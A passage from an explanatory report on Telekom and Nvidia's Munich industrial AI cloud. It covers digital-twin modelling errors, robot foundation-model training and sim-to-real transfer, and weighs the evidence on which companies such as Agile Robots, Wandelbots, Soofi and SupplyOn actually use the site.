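The layout may be out of date. If an electrician moved the control cabinet 15 centimetres towards the robot and nobody updated the plan, an arm that clears the cabinet by ten centimetres in the model would hit it in the factory. A new laser scan would show the cabinet's current position.

Machine data may also be missing. The leak tester's data sheet gives 55 seconds per test, but if the tester has to repeat the test on five percent of the pumps, the average rises to about 58 seconds per pump. The gain from the faster cell then shrinks from nine percent to four, as the last column of the table shows. Breakdowns reduce the output further, and the planners can't learn from the data sheet how often their own machine fails.

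Errors in the physics are harder to find. The robot's gripper presses on a 12-kilogram housing from two sides, and friction keeps the housing from slipping as long as:

2 × friction coefficient × gripping force ≥ mass × (gravity + upward acceleration)

With a gripping force of 400 newtons and a friction coefficient of 0.3, the gripper in the model can hold 240 newtons. The faster movement accelerates the housing at five metres per second squared and requires 178 newtons, so the model shows a secure grip. But a thin film of oil on the real housings lowers the coefficient to 0.2 and the limit to 160 newtons, so the real robot drops the housing. Nobody had noticed the error because the old movement, at two metres per second squared, required only 142 newtons.

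It makes sense to check that the model can reproduce last month's output before trusting its forecast for next month. That would probably reveal the repeated leak tests, but it would not reveal the wrong friction value, which makes no difference until the robot moves faster. Realistic graphics wouldn't reveal the error either, since an oily housing can look just like a dry one. For the riskiest part of a change, the planners still need a physical trial, such as lifting a few oily housings at the new speed.

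### Siemens's Digital Twin Composer

In January, Siemens (2026) introduced Digital Twin Composer, a program for building digital twins from a company's existing data. It uses Omniverse libraries to combine 2D and 3D models in one realistic scene. Users can connect the scene to quality records, PLC code, sensor readings and the software that manages production orders. In July, Siemens (2026) listed changes that customers could test with the program, including new factory layouts, added automation, higher production capacity and different warehouse routes for materials.

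Siemens advertises the program's use of real-time data. However, *Siemens Realize LIVE Europe 2026* (2026), by the analyst firm Verdantix, described production simulation as the program's main value and judged that the program could not yet take in live data and optimise it. Both accounts can be right if the program displays current readings but does not use them to improve the plan. This limit would hardly matter for the robot cell, but it could rule out the program for a company that wants a model to reschedule production during the day.

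It is unclear whether customers can use Digital Twin Composer in Munich. At the opening in February 2026, Kühn listed it among the solutions available to companies at the site. But Abolhassan wrote in *You're in when you're in* (2026) that T-Systems would add it "in the coming months". Neither Telekom nor Siemens appears to have announced since then that it is running there.

The program was not widely available at that point. In January, Siemens was offering it only to selected customers and planned to put it on its online marketplace in mid-2026. In April, Siemens said that KION, a German maker of forklifts and warehouse systems, would be the first company in Europe to use it, so the Munich cloud can't have had customers for the program in its first two months. Siemens presented it to British and Irish customers in July and expected to release it in India towards the end of the year. A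 manufacturer that wants to use it in Munich should ask for a working demonstration there before planning a project around it.

### EDAG's packages for smaller manufacturers

T-Systems (2026) announced in April that EDAG, a German company that develops vehicles and production plants for other manufacturers, would run its metys platform on T Cloud Public, T-Systems' general cloud service, and would also use the Munich GPUs. Metys, which EDAG calls an "industrial metaverse" platform, uses Omniverse libraries and OpenUSD to combine simulation, data analysis and AI models, from product design to manufacture. Its stored models and everyday functions can stay on ordinary servers, so customers need the GPUs only while they render a factory or train an AI model.

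EDAG plans to sell ready-made packages that include AI, simulation, cloud services and access to the Munich GPUs. If a package includes time with EDAG's engineers, that could be the most valuable part for a small manufacturer, which may have nobody who can convert design files, add missing weights and joints, or tell whether a simulation is plausible. T-Systems expects the packages to save materials, shorten development and lower energy use, but it gave no prices or measured results and named no manufacturer that had ordered one. Its announcement described the whole arrangement in the future tense, so factory models from metys may not be running on the Munich GPUs yet.

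### BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Schaeffler

The best-known factory twins in Nvidia's June 2025 announcement are older than the Munich cloud. According to Nvidia, BMW was building models of entire plants so that planners in different countries could work on a layout together. BMW also used the models to develop robots and camera-based AI before installing either in a real plant. Mercedes-Benz was designing and improving assembly lines in Omniverse.

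Schaeffler, a German supplier of bearings and vehicle parts with more than 100 plants, was creating its digital twins using Siemens applications that work with Omniverse. It was also working with the robot-software company Wandelbots to simulate and integrate robots. NVIDIA described the first uses as "progressing toward series maturity", meaning they were not yet ready for routine use.

NVIDIA did not say whose computers any of the three companies used. It named Microsoft's Azure cloud as a Schaeffler partner, so Azure may host some of the work, though not necessarily the twins. The three companies' projects are evidence of demand for factory twins but not of use of the Munich cloud, although the companies may have moved some of the work there since. NVIDIA said that Mercedes-Benz was reducing downtime, but gave no figure for this or for savings from the other companies' twins.

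### Savings with and without a baseline

The most detailed figures come from PepsiCo in the United States. The company wanted to combine drinks and snacks in new distribution centres while using as many of its existing buildings as possible. It modelled how goods would move through them, and Siemens reported 20 percent more throughput from the first deployment. CIMdata's *Siemens Realize LIVE 2026* (2026), an analyst report that Siemens partly funded, cited a PepsiCo manager who put the gain at "up to" 20 percent. The manager also said planning took weeks instead of months and investment costs fell by 10 to 15 percent.

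Siemens gave no figure in January or July for throughput before the change, so outsiders cannot tell how good the old arrangement was. The investment savings are presumably measured against an estimate of what PepsiCo would otherwise have spent. According to Siemens, PepsiCo used Teamcenter, which manages product data, and Plant Simulation alongside Digital Twin Composer, so the gain cannot be attributed to any one program.

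Siemens and PepsiCo also said that the model identified up to 90 percent of potential problems before anyone changed the real site. The value of this depends on which problems remain. If a project has 50 problems and the model finds 45, one of the other five could still stop the production line.

Siemens reported in October 2026 that virtual preparation could cut the engineering work for new circuit boards at its electronics factory in Erlangen by up to 85 percent. As a rough baseline, engineers previously needed several weeks to prepare the quality inspection, because they had to wait for physical prototypes before they could train the cameras. AI now generates realistic pictures from the boards' digital twins, so the training can start earlier.

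Siemens also wrote that its production planning system in Erlangen "can enable" cost savings of up to 20 percent, which is weaker than saying the factory achieved them. An AI agent proposes plans when new orders arrive, and a digital twin of the whole factory tests them before use. The savings figure covers the agent and the twin together. Siemens did not say which computers ran the system.

A manufacturer can get better evidence from its own first project with little extra work. Before moving the rack, the pump maker would record a normal month's output, product mix and hours lost to breakdowns, along with the model's prediction of 65 pumps an hour. If the line then makes 62 an hour, the company knows how much it gained and how far to trust the next prediction.

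## Training and testing robots

The robot in the pump maker's cell repeats one programmed movement, which works because every housing arrives at the same place on the rack. If the housings came jumbled in a crate, a programmer would need to write rules for every position a housing could be in. Instead, robot makers increasingly train an AI model on examples of the task. The model receives camera pictures, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the housing on the fixture", and calculates the next movements.

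A robot foundation model is a large model trained on data from many robots and tasks. A manufacturer can adapt it to a new task with fewer examples than a model trained from scratch would need.

### From a demonstration to the factory floor

To collect examples, a worker at the pump maker steers the arm by remote control while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and forces. Two hundred demonstrations of 30 seconds each come to less than two hours of recording and about 11 gigabytes of compressed video from three cameras. This is very little data, and nobody can download more from the internet, as developers of language models do with text. *Wo hierzulande Roboter Roboter bauen* (Christa, 2026), written after a visit to the Munich company Agile Robots, describes training data as the main bottleneck, ahead of the AI models.

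Simulation software can turn one demonstration into many. It copies the demonstration into a virtual cell, moves the housing a few centimetres, adjusts the arm's path to match and keeps the result if the housing still ends up on the fixture. It can also change the lighting and colours. Nvidia said in March 2025 that it had produced 780,000 such synthetic demonstrations in 11 hours for its robot foundation model GR00T N1, and that people would have needed 6,500 hours. These demonstrations are less varied than 780,000 human ones would be, because the software derived them all from a much smaller set of human demonstrations.

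The simplest way to train on demonstrations, called imitation learning, resembles the training of a surrogate model:

choose θ to minimise (1/N) × Σ ‖π(oᵢ; θ) − aᵢ‖²

- N is the number of recorded moments.
- oᵢ is what the cameras and sensors recorded at moment i, together with the instruction.
- aᵢ is the movement that the person made next.
- π(oᵢ; θ) is the movement that the network predicts, with θ again standing for its adjustable numbers.

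If the person moved the gripper 10 millimetres to the right and the network predicts 7 millimetres to the right and 4 down, the squared error is 3² + 4² = 25.

This formula can cause trouble when people solve a task in different ways. If half of them steer the arm left of a post and half steer it right, the prediction with the smallest average error goes straight into the post. GR00T N1 and many other recent models avoid this by starting from random numbers and refining them into one plausible movement, much as image generators produce a picture.

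Mistakes also build up, because a small error puts the arm in a position that no demonstration covered, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. If a task takes 300 decisions and each has a 0.1 percent chance of ruining it, the robot succeeds only 74 percent of the time. It therefore helps to record people recovering from mistakes as well as perfect runs.

In reinforcement learning, a virtual robot practises without demonstrations. It tries movements and receives points when it succeeds, and the training makes successful movements more likely. A simulation of 4,000 robots moving at normal speed produces five and a half months of practice every hour.

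Training a foundation model takes a large computer. Nvidia used roughly 50,000 GPU-hours on its older H100 chips to train GR00T N1. A Munich pod of 512 GPUs would need about four days for the same work, even if its B200s were no faster than H100s. Adapting the finished model to one task often takes a single server.

The developers test the model in simulation before it controls a real arm. Real trials are slow, and a small number of them leaves the success rate uncertain. If the robot succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could be from about 70 to 97 percent. A thousand virtual attempts narrow the uncertainty to about two percentage points either way, but that estimate applies only to the virtual robot.

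Engineers then copy the finished model to a computer in or beside the robot. GR00T N1 has about 2.2 billion parameters, which take up about 4.4 gigabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers, so it fits on a small machine such as Nvidia's Jetson. The programs that control the joints often send a command every millisecond, which is too fast for a round trip to a distant data centre. A network failure would also leave the arm without instructions while it holds a 12-kilogram housing. A distant server can make less urgent decisions, such as which crate to empty next.

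Once the robot is working, its failures are the most useful new training data. One robot with three cameras records about 108 gigabytes in two shifts. Uploading everything from a hundred such robots would fill a one-gigabit-per-second line 24 hours a day, so the factory would do better to send only the failures and a sample of the rest.

| Step | Where it can run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recording demonstrations | At the robot | A person has to control it |
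| Producing synthetic data | Large cloud | Thousands of scenes can run at once |
| Training a foundation model | Large cloud | Tens of thousands of GPU-hours |
| Adapting it to one task | Cloud or a server in the factory | Much less computing |
| Testing in simulation | Large cloud | Thousands of independent attempts |
| Controlling the joints | On or beside the robot | Response within milliseconds |
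| Choosing new training data | In the factory | It reduces the amount to upload |

### Why skills fail outside the simulation

A model that succeeds in almost every virtual attempt may fail on the real robot, a problem researchers call the sim-to-real gap. The pump maker's robot, which dropped the oily housings, was one example.

Cameras cause similar failures because a virtual housing may have a uniform grey surface, while real ones have scratches and reflect the afternoon sun. Real motors respond a few milliseconds late, and gears have some play. Cables, seals and other soft parts are especially difficult to simulate because they can bend in countless ways. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, since it rewards any movement that works in the simulation, including one that works only because of an error in the simulated physics.

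The pump maker could measure everything more carefully, but the amount of oil will still vary from one housing to the next. A common remedy, domain randomisation, is to change the simulation for every attempt. In symbols:

choose θ to maximise the average of S(θ, ξ) over many random values of ξ

Here ξ stands for the conditions of one attempt, such as friction, weight, lighting and motor delay, and S is 1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails. The training now favours movements that work under most conditions rather than under one exact set.

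For the gripper, the developers might vary the friction coefficient between 0.15 and 0.4. With the old gripping force of 400 newtons and a coefficient of 0.2, the robot can accelerate the housing upwards at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared. To keep the faster acceleration of five metres per second squared, it has to grip with at least 444 newtons, or 592 if the coefficient is 0.15. A model trained on the whole range would learn to grip harder or lift more slowly, and the real oil film would be one more variation of the kind it had trained on.

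This makes the robot somewhat slower, since it handles dry housings with the caution that oily ones require. A model with a short memory can lose less speed, because it can detect the housing slipping at the start of the lift and slow down only then. Too wide a range also causes problems. At a coefficient of 0.05, even holding the housing motionless takes almost 1,200 newtons, which might damage it, and training may not produce a movement that works.

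OpenAI measured the effect in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), in which a robot hand turned a block to a series of requested positions. After training in varied simulations, the real hand typically reached 13 positions in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck, compared with zero after training in a simulation without the variations.

Randomisation only covers conditions the developers thought of and the simulator can represent. If nobody includes a housing with a plastic cap still on it, the robot gets no practice with one. Developers therefore usually add some real demonstrations to the synthetic ones. Nvidia said combining the two improved GR00T N1's performance by 40 percent compared with using real data alone.

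### What a foundation model added in one test

Nvidia's *GR00T N1* (2025) tested how much a ready-trained model helps on a real humanoid robot, the GR-1 from the Chinese company Fourier. The researchers set it 13 tasks, generally with ten trials each. They included putting objects into containers, using drawers and cabinets, packing machine parts and passing objects between two robots. For comparison, the researchers trained a smaller model of an established type, called a diffusion policy, from scratch on the same demonstrations. Both models learned once from all the demonstrations and once from a tenth of them. The success rates include partial credit for half-finished tasks:

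| Tasks | From scratch, 10% of data | GR00T N1, 10% of data | From scratch, all data | GR00T N1, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place (5) | 3% | 35% | 36% | 82% |
| Drawers and cabinets (3) | 14% | 62% | 39% | 71% |
| Industrial objects (3) | 7% | 31% | 61% | 70% |
| Two robots together (2) | 28% | 50% | 63% | 83% |
| Average | 10% | 43% | 46% | 77% |

Trained on a tenth of the demonstrations, GR00T N1 did almost as well on average as the other model trained on all of them. For a manufacturer, that could mean recording demonstrations for a day instead of two weeks. But the industrial tasks benefited least. On those, GR00T N1 with a tenth of the demonstrations scored only half as high as the other model with all of them. When both models used all the demonstrations, GR00T N1 led by nine points, which could be chance because there were only three industrial tasks with about ten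 trials each.

Nvidia tested its own product in a laboratory and has since released newer versions. The scores are therefore better evidence that ready-trained models help than of what robots can do now. A factory also needs far higher success rates. A robot that handles 60 pumps an hour and succeeds 99 percent of the time still fails about once every 100 minutes, and someone has to clear the fault.

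### Agile Robots

Agile Robots builds robot arms, hands and mobile platforms, and trains its own robot foundation models. Former employees of the German Aerospace Center founded the company in 2018. In November 2025, Agile Robots called itself an "anchor-customer" of the Munich cloud and said it would start training there in 2026. It reported revenue of around €200 million for 2024 and more than 20,000 installed robotic solutions. Unlike most AI companies, it therefore has recordings from working factories, including its own.

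Agile Robots wrote in an undated blog post that it uses the Munich cloud to train its models and generate synthetic training data. These steps benefit most from a large site. Hacker also described a plan to include Omniverse libraries and to test and validate models there for entire fleets of robots. Agile Robots worked with Omniverse before the cloud existed, so its use of the software alone is not evidence of work in Munich.

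The dates of the training are less clear. Before the opening, heise's *Munich robotics company Agile Robots showcases its first humanoid robot* reported the company's statement that the model for its humanoid was being trained in the Munich cloud, which must have meant a plan or early access. On the opening day, Agile Robots' *Agile ONE powers up Europe’s largest AI factory* (2026) still said the company "will train its foundation model" there. The humanoid pressed the start button while Germany's finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, watched. Agile Robots has apparently not published how many GPUs it rents, how long a training run takes or how much its robots have improved since.

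Agile Robots gave its most detailed demonstration at the Automatica trade fair in 2025, before the Munich site opened. A visitor told the two-armed H10-W robot in ordinary language to replace hard drives in a server. The robot moved to the rack, found the slots, pulled out the old drives and inserted new ones. The company said that the process relied almost entirely on foundation models with "zero-shot capabilities", meaning they can handle a task without examples of that exact task. But it did not say how many times the robot tried or failed, and a server rack is an unusually orderly workplace, with standard-size slots in fixed positions.

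Agile Robots also says its robots can learn new tasks in hours instead of weeks. This is plausible if the hours are the time it takes to adapt a pretrained model, not counting its original training, and the weeks are the time it takes to program a conventional robot. The company did not name a task for which it had measured both times.

Agile Robots introduced its humanoid, Agile ONE, in November 2025 to fetch materials, load machines, use tools and handle small parts (Agile Robots, 2025). Its control system has three layers, for planning the task, reacting quickly and making fine movements. This design suits a split between cloud and robot, because planning can tolerate a delay that would make a hand drop a screw, but the company has not said which layers run where. According to Agile Robots' *The next evolution in Physical AI*, each hand has 21 joints with force and touch sensors, and the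 robot walks at two metres per second. The training data combines recordings from production, simulations, remote-controlled robots and people at what the company calls "data farms".

Bergmeier (2026), in *Agile ONE humanoid robot for industrial applications*, described the humanoid as a supplement to existing automation, for tasks that are hard to standardise. That limit is sensible because the pump maker's fixed arm will press bearings faster and more cheaply than a walking robot could. Agile ONE was in series production by November 2026, according to a photo caption in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Milliardenbewertung*, which also reported that the company had raised $500 million. People still do the final assembly of the humanoids at a plant in Fürstenfeldbruck, near Munich (Ciupek, 2026, *GTC in Berlin*).

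In October, Agile Robots announced a smaller humanoid with Nvidia. Reuters' *Germany’s Agile to make up to 2,000 humanoid robots with Nvidia* (2026) reported that the company planned to build up to 2,000 of the robots the following year for universities and corporate research laboratories rather than factories. The robots could provide data from many new tasks if the laboratories agree to share it.

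Some of the company's AI comes from outside Munich. In March 2026, Agile Robots formed a research partnership with Google DeepMind to put Google's Gemini Robotics foundation models on its hardware (Agile Robots, 2026). Automation World's *Google DeepMind and Agile Robotics Combine Robotics Platforms* (2026) reported that data from working robots would help improve Google's models. A manufacturer that chooses Agile Robots because it trains its AI in Germany should therefore ask which model its robot will use and where its factory's recordings will go.

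### Wandelbots

Wandelbots, a software company in Dresden, makes NOVA, a platform for programming robots from different manufacturers. Every large robot maker has its own controller and programming language, so a factory with four makes of robot needs people who know four systems, and it has to rewrite programs when it replaces one make with another. With NOVA, a developer writes a command such as "move the gripper to this point" once, and the platform translates it for each controller. NVIDIA describes NOVA as compatible with all major robot brands and has used Volkswagen's Saxon subsidiary as an example.

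NOVA also connects to Isaac Sim, Nvidia's Omniverse-based robot simulator. Nvidia describes a method called ghost teaching, in which the developer drags a virtual gripper or workpiece to the desired position and the software copies that position into the robot's program. The developer can watch the movement at once and correct it before a real arm moves. This requires far less computing than training a foundation model, and a workstation with one graphics card may be enough for a single cell. A large cloud becomes useful when a company wants to test many cells or produce large amounts of training data.

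In 2025, Schaeffler tried the approach on a task it had considered impossible to automate because the material was soft, according to a company announcement, ManufacturingTomorrow's *From Simulation to Scale* (2025). The robot performed the task first in simulation and then in reality, without reprogramming. This is encouraging because soft materials are among the hardest to simulate. But the announcement did not report how often the robot succeeded, and the project predates the Munich cloud.

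At the Berlin presentation in November 2025, Wandelbots showed robots working on factory floors, and Hacker wrote that NOVA "will run" on the cloud for testing, training, optimisation and deployment. The following April, Deutsche Telekom's *Hanover Trade Fair 2026* (2026) described Wandelbots as a customer that already combines data from different production sites in the cloud, analyses it and supplies training data for robots. According to Telekom, users can then improve movements without programming each robot separately, and they save time and money when installing new systems. Wandelbots's chief revenue officer, Katharina Jessa, gave positive feedback at the fair, but Telekom did not say how much time or money any factory had saved.

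Telekom also wrote that Wandelbots uses the data "in real time". This probably means monitoring or adjusting a process over seconds or minutes, since controlling a robot's joints directly from Munich would be too slow.

Pooling data could help a great deal. If ten factories each record 50 failed grips a month, a shared model could learn from all 500. But it is hard to persuade factories to contribute, because a recording of a robot at work may also show an unreleased product or reveal how fast the line runs. At the same fair, experts from RoX, a publicly funded robotics research project with 22 companies, said firms find it extremely hard to share data because they fear disclosing sensitive information. The experts favoured direct exchange between companies over a central pool. Wandelbots could reduce the risk by keeping each customer's data separate, but each model would then learn only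 from one customer's failures.

Hacker wrote in June 2025 that NEURA Robotics, another German robot maker, would also use the cloud's computing power for its robot training centres. Schindera did not name the company among the partners in November, however.

### Quantum Systems

Quantum Systems is a German drone maker with defence customers. A surveillance drone and a factory robot both have to interpret camera images and choose movements, but in very different conditions. The pump maker can fence off its robot, control the lighting and stop the line after a mistake. A drone flies through wind, fog and rain, cannot stop in the air if it has fixed wings, and may lose its radio link if an opponent jams it.

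More of a drone's AI therefore has to run on board, on a light, low-power computer. Developers can still train the model in a large data centre. Simulation is even more valuable than for factory robots, since a failed test flight can destroy the drone. Developers would vary the wind, visibility, camera noise and loss of satellite navigation instead of friction and lighting. Rare mistakes also matter more. If a drone checks ten pictures a second for vehicles and wrongly reports one in 10,000 of them, its operator gets a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

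It is unknown whether Quantum Systems does any of this in Munich. Schindera listed the company among the partners in November 2025 and quoted its co-chief executive, Sven Kruck, who welcomed the project as a step towards secure European AI infrastructure and said it "can play a vital role" in training AI models. He mentioned the company's software suite, MOSAIC UXS, as an example of making different systems work together, but did not say that Quantum Systems would train models, run MOSAIC or rent GPUs in Munich.

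His statement is an endorsement, and a drone maker has reasons to give one without being a customer. Its buyers want technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, and a European data centre helps it argue that it can provide this. Using the cloud would also raise questions that a pump maker rarely faces, such as whether a defence ministry allows its recordings to leave the ministry's own computers. Neither company has described a project, which may be due to secrecy, but it is equally possible that no project exists.

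### The declaration of October 2026

On 19 October 2026, Germany's economy and research ministries signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia on "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots, machines and vehicles. EconoTimes' *Germany Seeks to Bring Smaller Firms Into NVIDIA Physical AI Plan* (2026) reported that the government wants specialised, open models for industry that draw on German companies' data and engineering knowledge. These models could build on Nvidia's Nemotron language models and its Cosmos models, which can generate video of physical scenes for training robots. Plattform Industrie 4.0, a network of companies, researchers, trade groups and policymakers, is supposed to involve smaller firms.

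The public announcements do not commit anyone to an amount of money, a number of GPUs or a delivery date. *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted the missing budget and timetable, and *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the economy ministry gave no further details. A declaration of intent normally creates no duty to deliver anything. Nvidia also said it planned to invest in Agile Robots and three other German start-ups, but did not give the amounts. These investments are separate from the declaration, though one of them would make Nvidia both a part-owner of a Munich customer and its chip supplier.

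The government's plan addresses the shortage of training data. At the signing event, Chancellor Friedrich Merz asked companies to let AI use their data and called the data held by smaller firms a real advantage for Germany. But many of these firms lag in digitalisation, partly because they fear losing control of their data, according to Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Deal mit Nvidia*. The chancellor's appeal alone will not change that. A firm would want to know who can see its recordings, whether it can withdraw them and what it gets in return, especially if its competitors can also use the finished model.

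The declaration, as announced, does not mention the Munich cloud. Four days before the signing, Handelsblatt reported on an earlier proposal involving hundreds of millions of euros in public money, according to EconoTimes. Under it, the government was expected to pay for computing capacity and model training through Telekom's cloud. If the proposal goes ahead, the work will have to fit on a site that Abolhassan described as sold out in November, or wait for the new chips.

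## Who signed on and what fills the cloud

Telekom, its partners and the press have named more than two dozen organisations in connection with the Munich cloud, but there is evidence of use for far fewer. The most recent list of users, from Telekom's press conference on 9 November 2026, contains seven companies and a language-model project. Bernhard, who reported the list, indicated that there were others.

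### Users, partners and mere names

Telekom's lists mix customers with suppliers. In November 2025, Schindera announced the "first customers and users" and wrote that about ten companies already belonged to the cloud's "ecosystem". The ten or so included SAP and Siemens, which supply software for the cloud. A supplier can bring in customers without renting many chips itself.

Other companies linked to the project have voiced support for it. ARY News' *Nvidia, Deutsche Telekom to build €1-billion AI data centre in Munich* counted Deutsche Bank among the early partners. The bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, praised the cloud in Telekom's announcement, but he spoke as a backer of Made for Germany, a campaign by more than 100 companies to strengthen the country's economy, and did not mention any work the bank would do in Munich. The consulting firm EY said it was proud to be part of the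 project but did not name a task either.

Deutsche Telekom's *Europe's first AI factory*, a collection of press material about the Munich cloud, can also mislead readers because it links to deals with Volkswagen and the software company Scheer that are for other Telekom clouds.

The table puts each organisation in the highest category that the evidence supports:

| Evidence | Organisation | Workload | Source and date |
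|---|---|---|---|
| Reported user | Agile Robots | Training robot models | Kühn, Feb. 2026; Bernhard, Nov. 2026 |
| Reported user | PhysicsX | Training models that predict simulation results | Kühn, Feb. 2026; Bernhard, Nov. 2026 |
| Reported user | Soofi, through Leibniz University Hannover | Training a language model | Kühn, Feb. 2026; Bernhard, Nov. 2026 |
| Reported user | Noxtua | Legal AI | WebWire, June 2026; Bernhard, Nov. 2026 |
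| Reported user | Daimler Truck | Testing vehicle functions | Bernhard, Nov. 2026 |
| Reported user | Wandelbots | Robot data and training | Bernhard, Nov. 2026 |
| Reported user | Siemens (also a supplier) | Not specified | Bernhard, Nov. 2026 |
| Reported user | Currenta | Not specified | Bernhard, Nov. 2026 |
| Announced partnership | SupplyOn | Purchasing agents | WebWire, June 2026 |
| Announced partnership | EDAG | Factory models | WebWire, June 2026 |
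| Announced partnership | Quantum Systems | Not specified | Schindera, Nov. 2025; WebWire, June 2026 |
| Announced partnership | Perplexity | Running AI models | Schindera, Nov. 2025 |
| Software supplier | SAP | Business applications | Kühn, Feb. 2026 |
| Software supplier | ServiceNow | Office workflows | Langkamp, March 2026 |
| Software supplier | vCluster Labs | Separating customers' jobs | Its own announcement, Oct. 2026 |
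| Only named | BMW, Mercedes-Benz | Vehicle simulation, as customers of Siemens | Schindera, Nov. 2025 |
| Only named | Volvo Cars, Schaeffler, Maserati, Ascendance | Nvidia-based software, not in Munich | Nvidia, June 2025 |
| Only named | NEURA Robotics | Robot training | Nvidia's blog, June 2025 |
| Only named | Volkswagen | Contract for T Cloud Private | Deutsche Telekom |
| Only named | Scheer | Partnership on T Cloud Public | Deutsche Telekom |
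| Only named | Deutsche Bank, EY | None | Schindera, Nov. 2025 |

EDAG and Quantum Systems are borderline cases. In a June 2026 announcement on WebWire, T-Systems listed both among the companies "already using" the cloud. But in April it had described EDAG's project entirely in the future tense. T-Systems described Quantum Systems as developing and operating autonomous systems, which is the company's whole business rather than a specific workload in Munich. Neither company was on the November list.

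Most of the evidence comes from Telekom, even for the reported users. Agile Robots, PhysicsX and Soofi have confirmed their involvement themselves, but Daimler Truck and Currenta do not appear to have described what they do on the cloud.

### The carmakers

Siemens named BMW and Mercedes-Benz only as Siemens customers that could run simulations in Munich, and they are the names most likely to be mistaken for confirmed users of the cloud. Before the cloud existed, Nvidia had also named both, along with Volvo Cars, Schaeffler and Maserati, as users of software that runs on Nvidia's products.

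Volkswagen has signed a large contract with T-Systems for T Cloud Private, not the Industrial AI Cloud. T Cloud Private is to be the central infrastructure for applications across the Volkswagen Group. The deal includes access to the Munich GPUs, so Volkswagen could run work there without much preparation, but neither company appears to have reported that it does.

None of these manufacturers seems to have announced a contract for the Munich cloud since then, but they could still be using it. If BMW ran an airflow simulation there through Siemens's software service, T-Systems' customer would be Siemens, and BMW's name might not appear anywhere. Carmakers also have reasons to keep their development work quiet. But Telekom would gain a lot from naming BMW or Mercedes-Benz as a customer, and in November it presented Daimler Truck instead.

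### Soofi and the time it takes to train a language model

The contract for Soofi (Sovereign Open-Source Foundation Models) is one of the best documented. Leibniz University Hannover awarded it to Telekom after an international tender. Jörg Bienert, managing director of the German AI Association, told Kühn that seven research institutions and two start-ups were working on the model, and that Telekom won because of its modern infrastructure and good service. A tender is better evidence of demand than a partnership, because the buyer can compare offers and has to pay.

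The planned model has about 100 billion parameters. For a model that uses all its parameters for every word fragment, a common estimate of the training work is:

calculations = 6 × parameters × word fragments in the training text

Two of the six calculations predict the next fragment, and the other four work out how to correct the parameter. A B200's advertised speed is 2,250 trillion 16-bit calculations per second. Large training runs often achieve around 40 percent of that, or about 900 trillion.

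The amount of text matters as much as the size of the model. Twenty fragments per parameter, or two trillion in all, is a well-known rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. Many developers use far more text, because extra training improves the model without making it more expensive to run. Here are the results for both cases:

| Training text | Calculations | GPU-hours | On one Munich pod (512 GPUs) | On two pods |
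|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion fragments | 1.2 trillion trillion | 370,000 | 30 days | 15 days |
| 10 trillion fragments | 6 trillion trillion | 1.85 million | 151 days | 75 days |

Compute is the bottleneck, not memory. Nine B200s could hold the roughly 1.6 terabytes required to train 100 billion parameters, but they would take more than 23 years to finish the larger run.

The estimate could be far off in either direction. Some language models use only a small part of their parameters for each fragment. If Soofi's model used a tenth of them, training would take about a tenth of the time. But such a project also needs trial runs with smaller models, restarts after failures and further training on questions and answers, which could easily double the total.

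Soofi was still training in Munich in November 2026, nine months after the opening, according to Bernhard. Two pods running since February would have finished even the larger run by the end of April, so the project may have started later, rented fewer chips, used more text or trained several models. Neither Bernhard nor T-Systems, in its June announcement, mentioned a finished model or how many GPUs Soofi was using.

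Even a large language model would not keep the Munich cloud busy for long. If 7,168 of the chips are B200s, as the number of pods suggests, they provide about 63 million GPU-hours a year. The larger run would use three percent of that. T-Systems would need more than 30 runs of this size a year to keep the site busy with such work.

At a Handelsblatt conference around the beginning of June, Höttges dismissed the idea that German industry would produce its own language model, because Germany had no company to rival OpenAI or Anthropic, according to osna.fm's *Telekom Doubles AI Server Power in Munich*. He expected demand for much larger data centres to come only from government and from industrial applications that use companies' own production data.

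### SupplyOn's purchasing agents

AI-native Sourcing is the first product for the Munich cloud from SupplyOn, the supply chain network. Its AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps, help a buyer choose suppliers, evaluate bids and prepare a purchasing decision. T-Systems said all the AI processing takes place in the Munich data centre.

Suppose the pump maker from the earlier examples needs 20,000 bearings. An agent could search the network for suitable suppliers, send them the drawing and read their replies. One supplier asks €9.40 per bearing plus €6,000 for tools. Another asks €9.60 with the tools included, but has a minimum order of 25,000. To compare the bids, the agent has to work out the total and the price per bearing for each, including tools. The first comes to €194,000, or €9.70 per bearing. The second costs less per bearing but €240,000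 in total, so it is the better choice only if the pump maker can use the other 5,000.

If the agent overlooked the minimum order, it would recommend the wrong bid, and the recommendation would still look reasonable. The buyer therefore needs to see the passages the comparison is based on as well as the result.

This work needs little computing. Thirty bids of 20 pages each contain about 400,000 word fragments. A language model with 70 billion parameters could read them in about 40 seconds on one B200, assuming 30 percent of the chip's 8-bit speed. If all 140,000 companies in SupplyOn's network ran one such comparison every day, the reading would keep fewer than 70 GPUs busy around the clock. Agents also write intermediate results and reread documents, so the real number might be ten times higher. That would still be less than a tenth of the site's GPUs, though the share would be higher during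 office hours, when most of the work would arrive.

It is unclear how many buyers use the product yet. The announcement said that SupplyOn "uses" the cloud for it, but also that companies "will gain access" to the computing power. SupplyOn plans to add more agents for planning, quality assurance, electronic invoices and risk management after the launch.

### Legal questions, searches and office work

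Noxtua, a German company, is building an AI system for lawyers that can analyse more than 60 million legal documents, according to WebWire. The computing power this requires depends on how the system uses the documents.

The usual method that needs little computing power is to build a search index. A small AI model converts each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so a search about a tenant's deposit also finds rulings that use different words. A language model then writes an answer based on the best matches. If each document has 5,000 word fragments and the indexing model has a billion parameters, one DGX B200 could index the whole collection in about a day.

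Noxtua could also train a language model on the documents. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on them once would take almost 39,000 GPU-hours, or 25 days on 64 B200s. This can teach the model legal language, but the model would still need the index to cite the right ruling and to cover new rulings. T-Systems did not say which method Noxtua uses or how many GPUs Noxtua rents.

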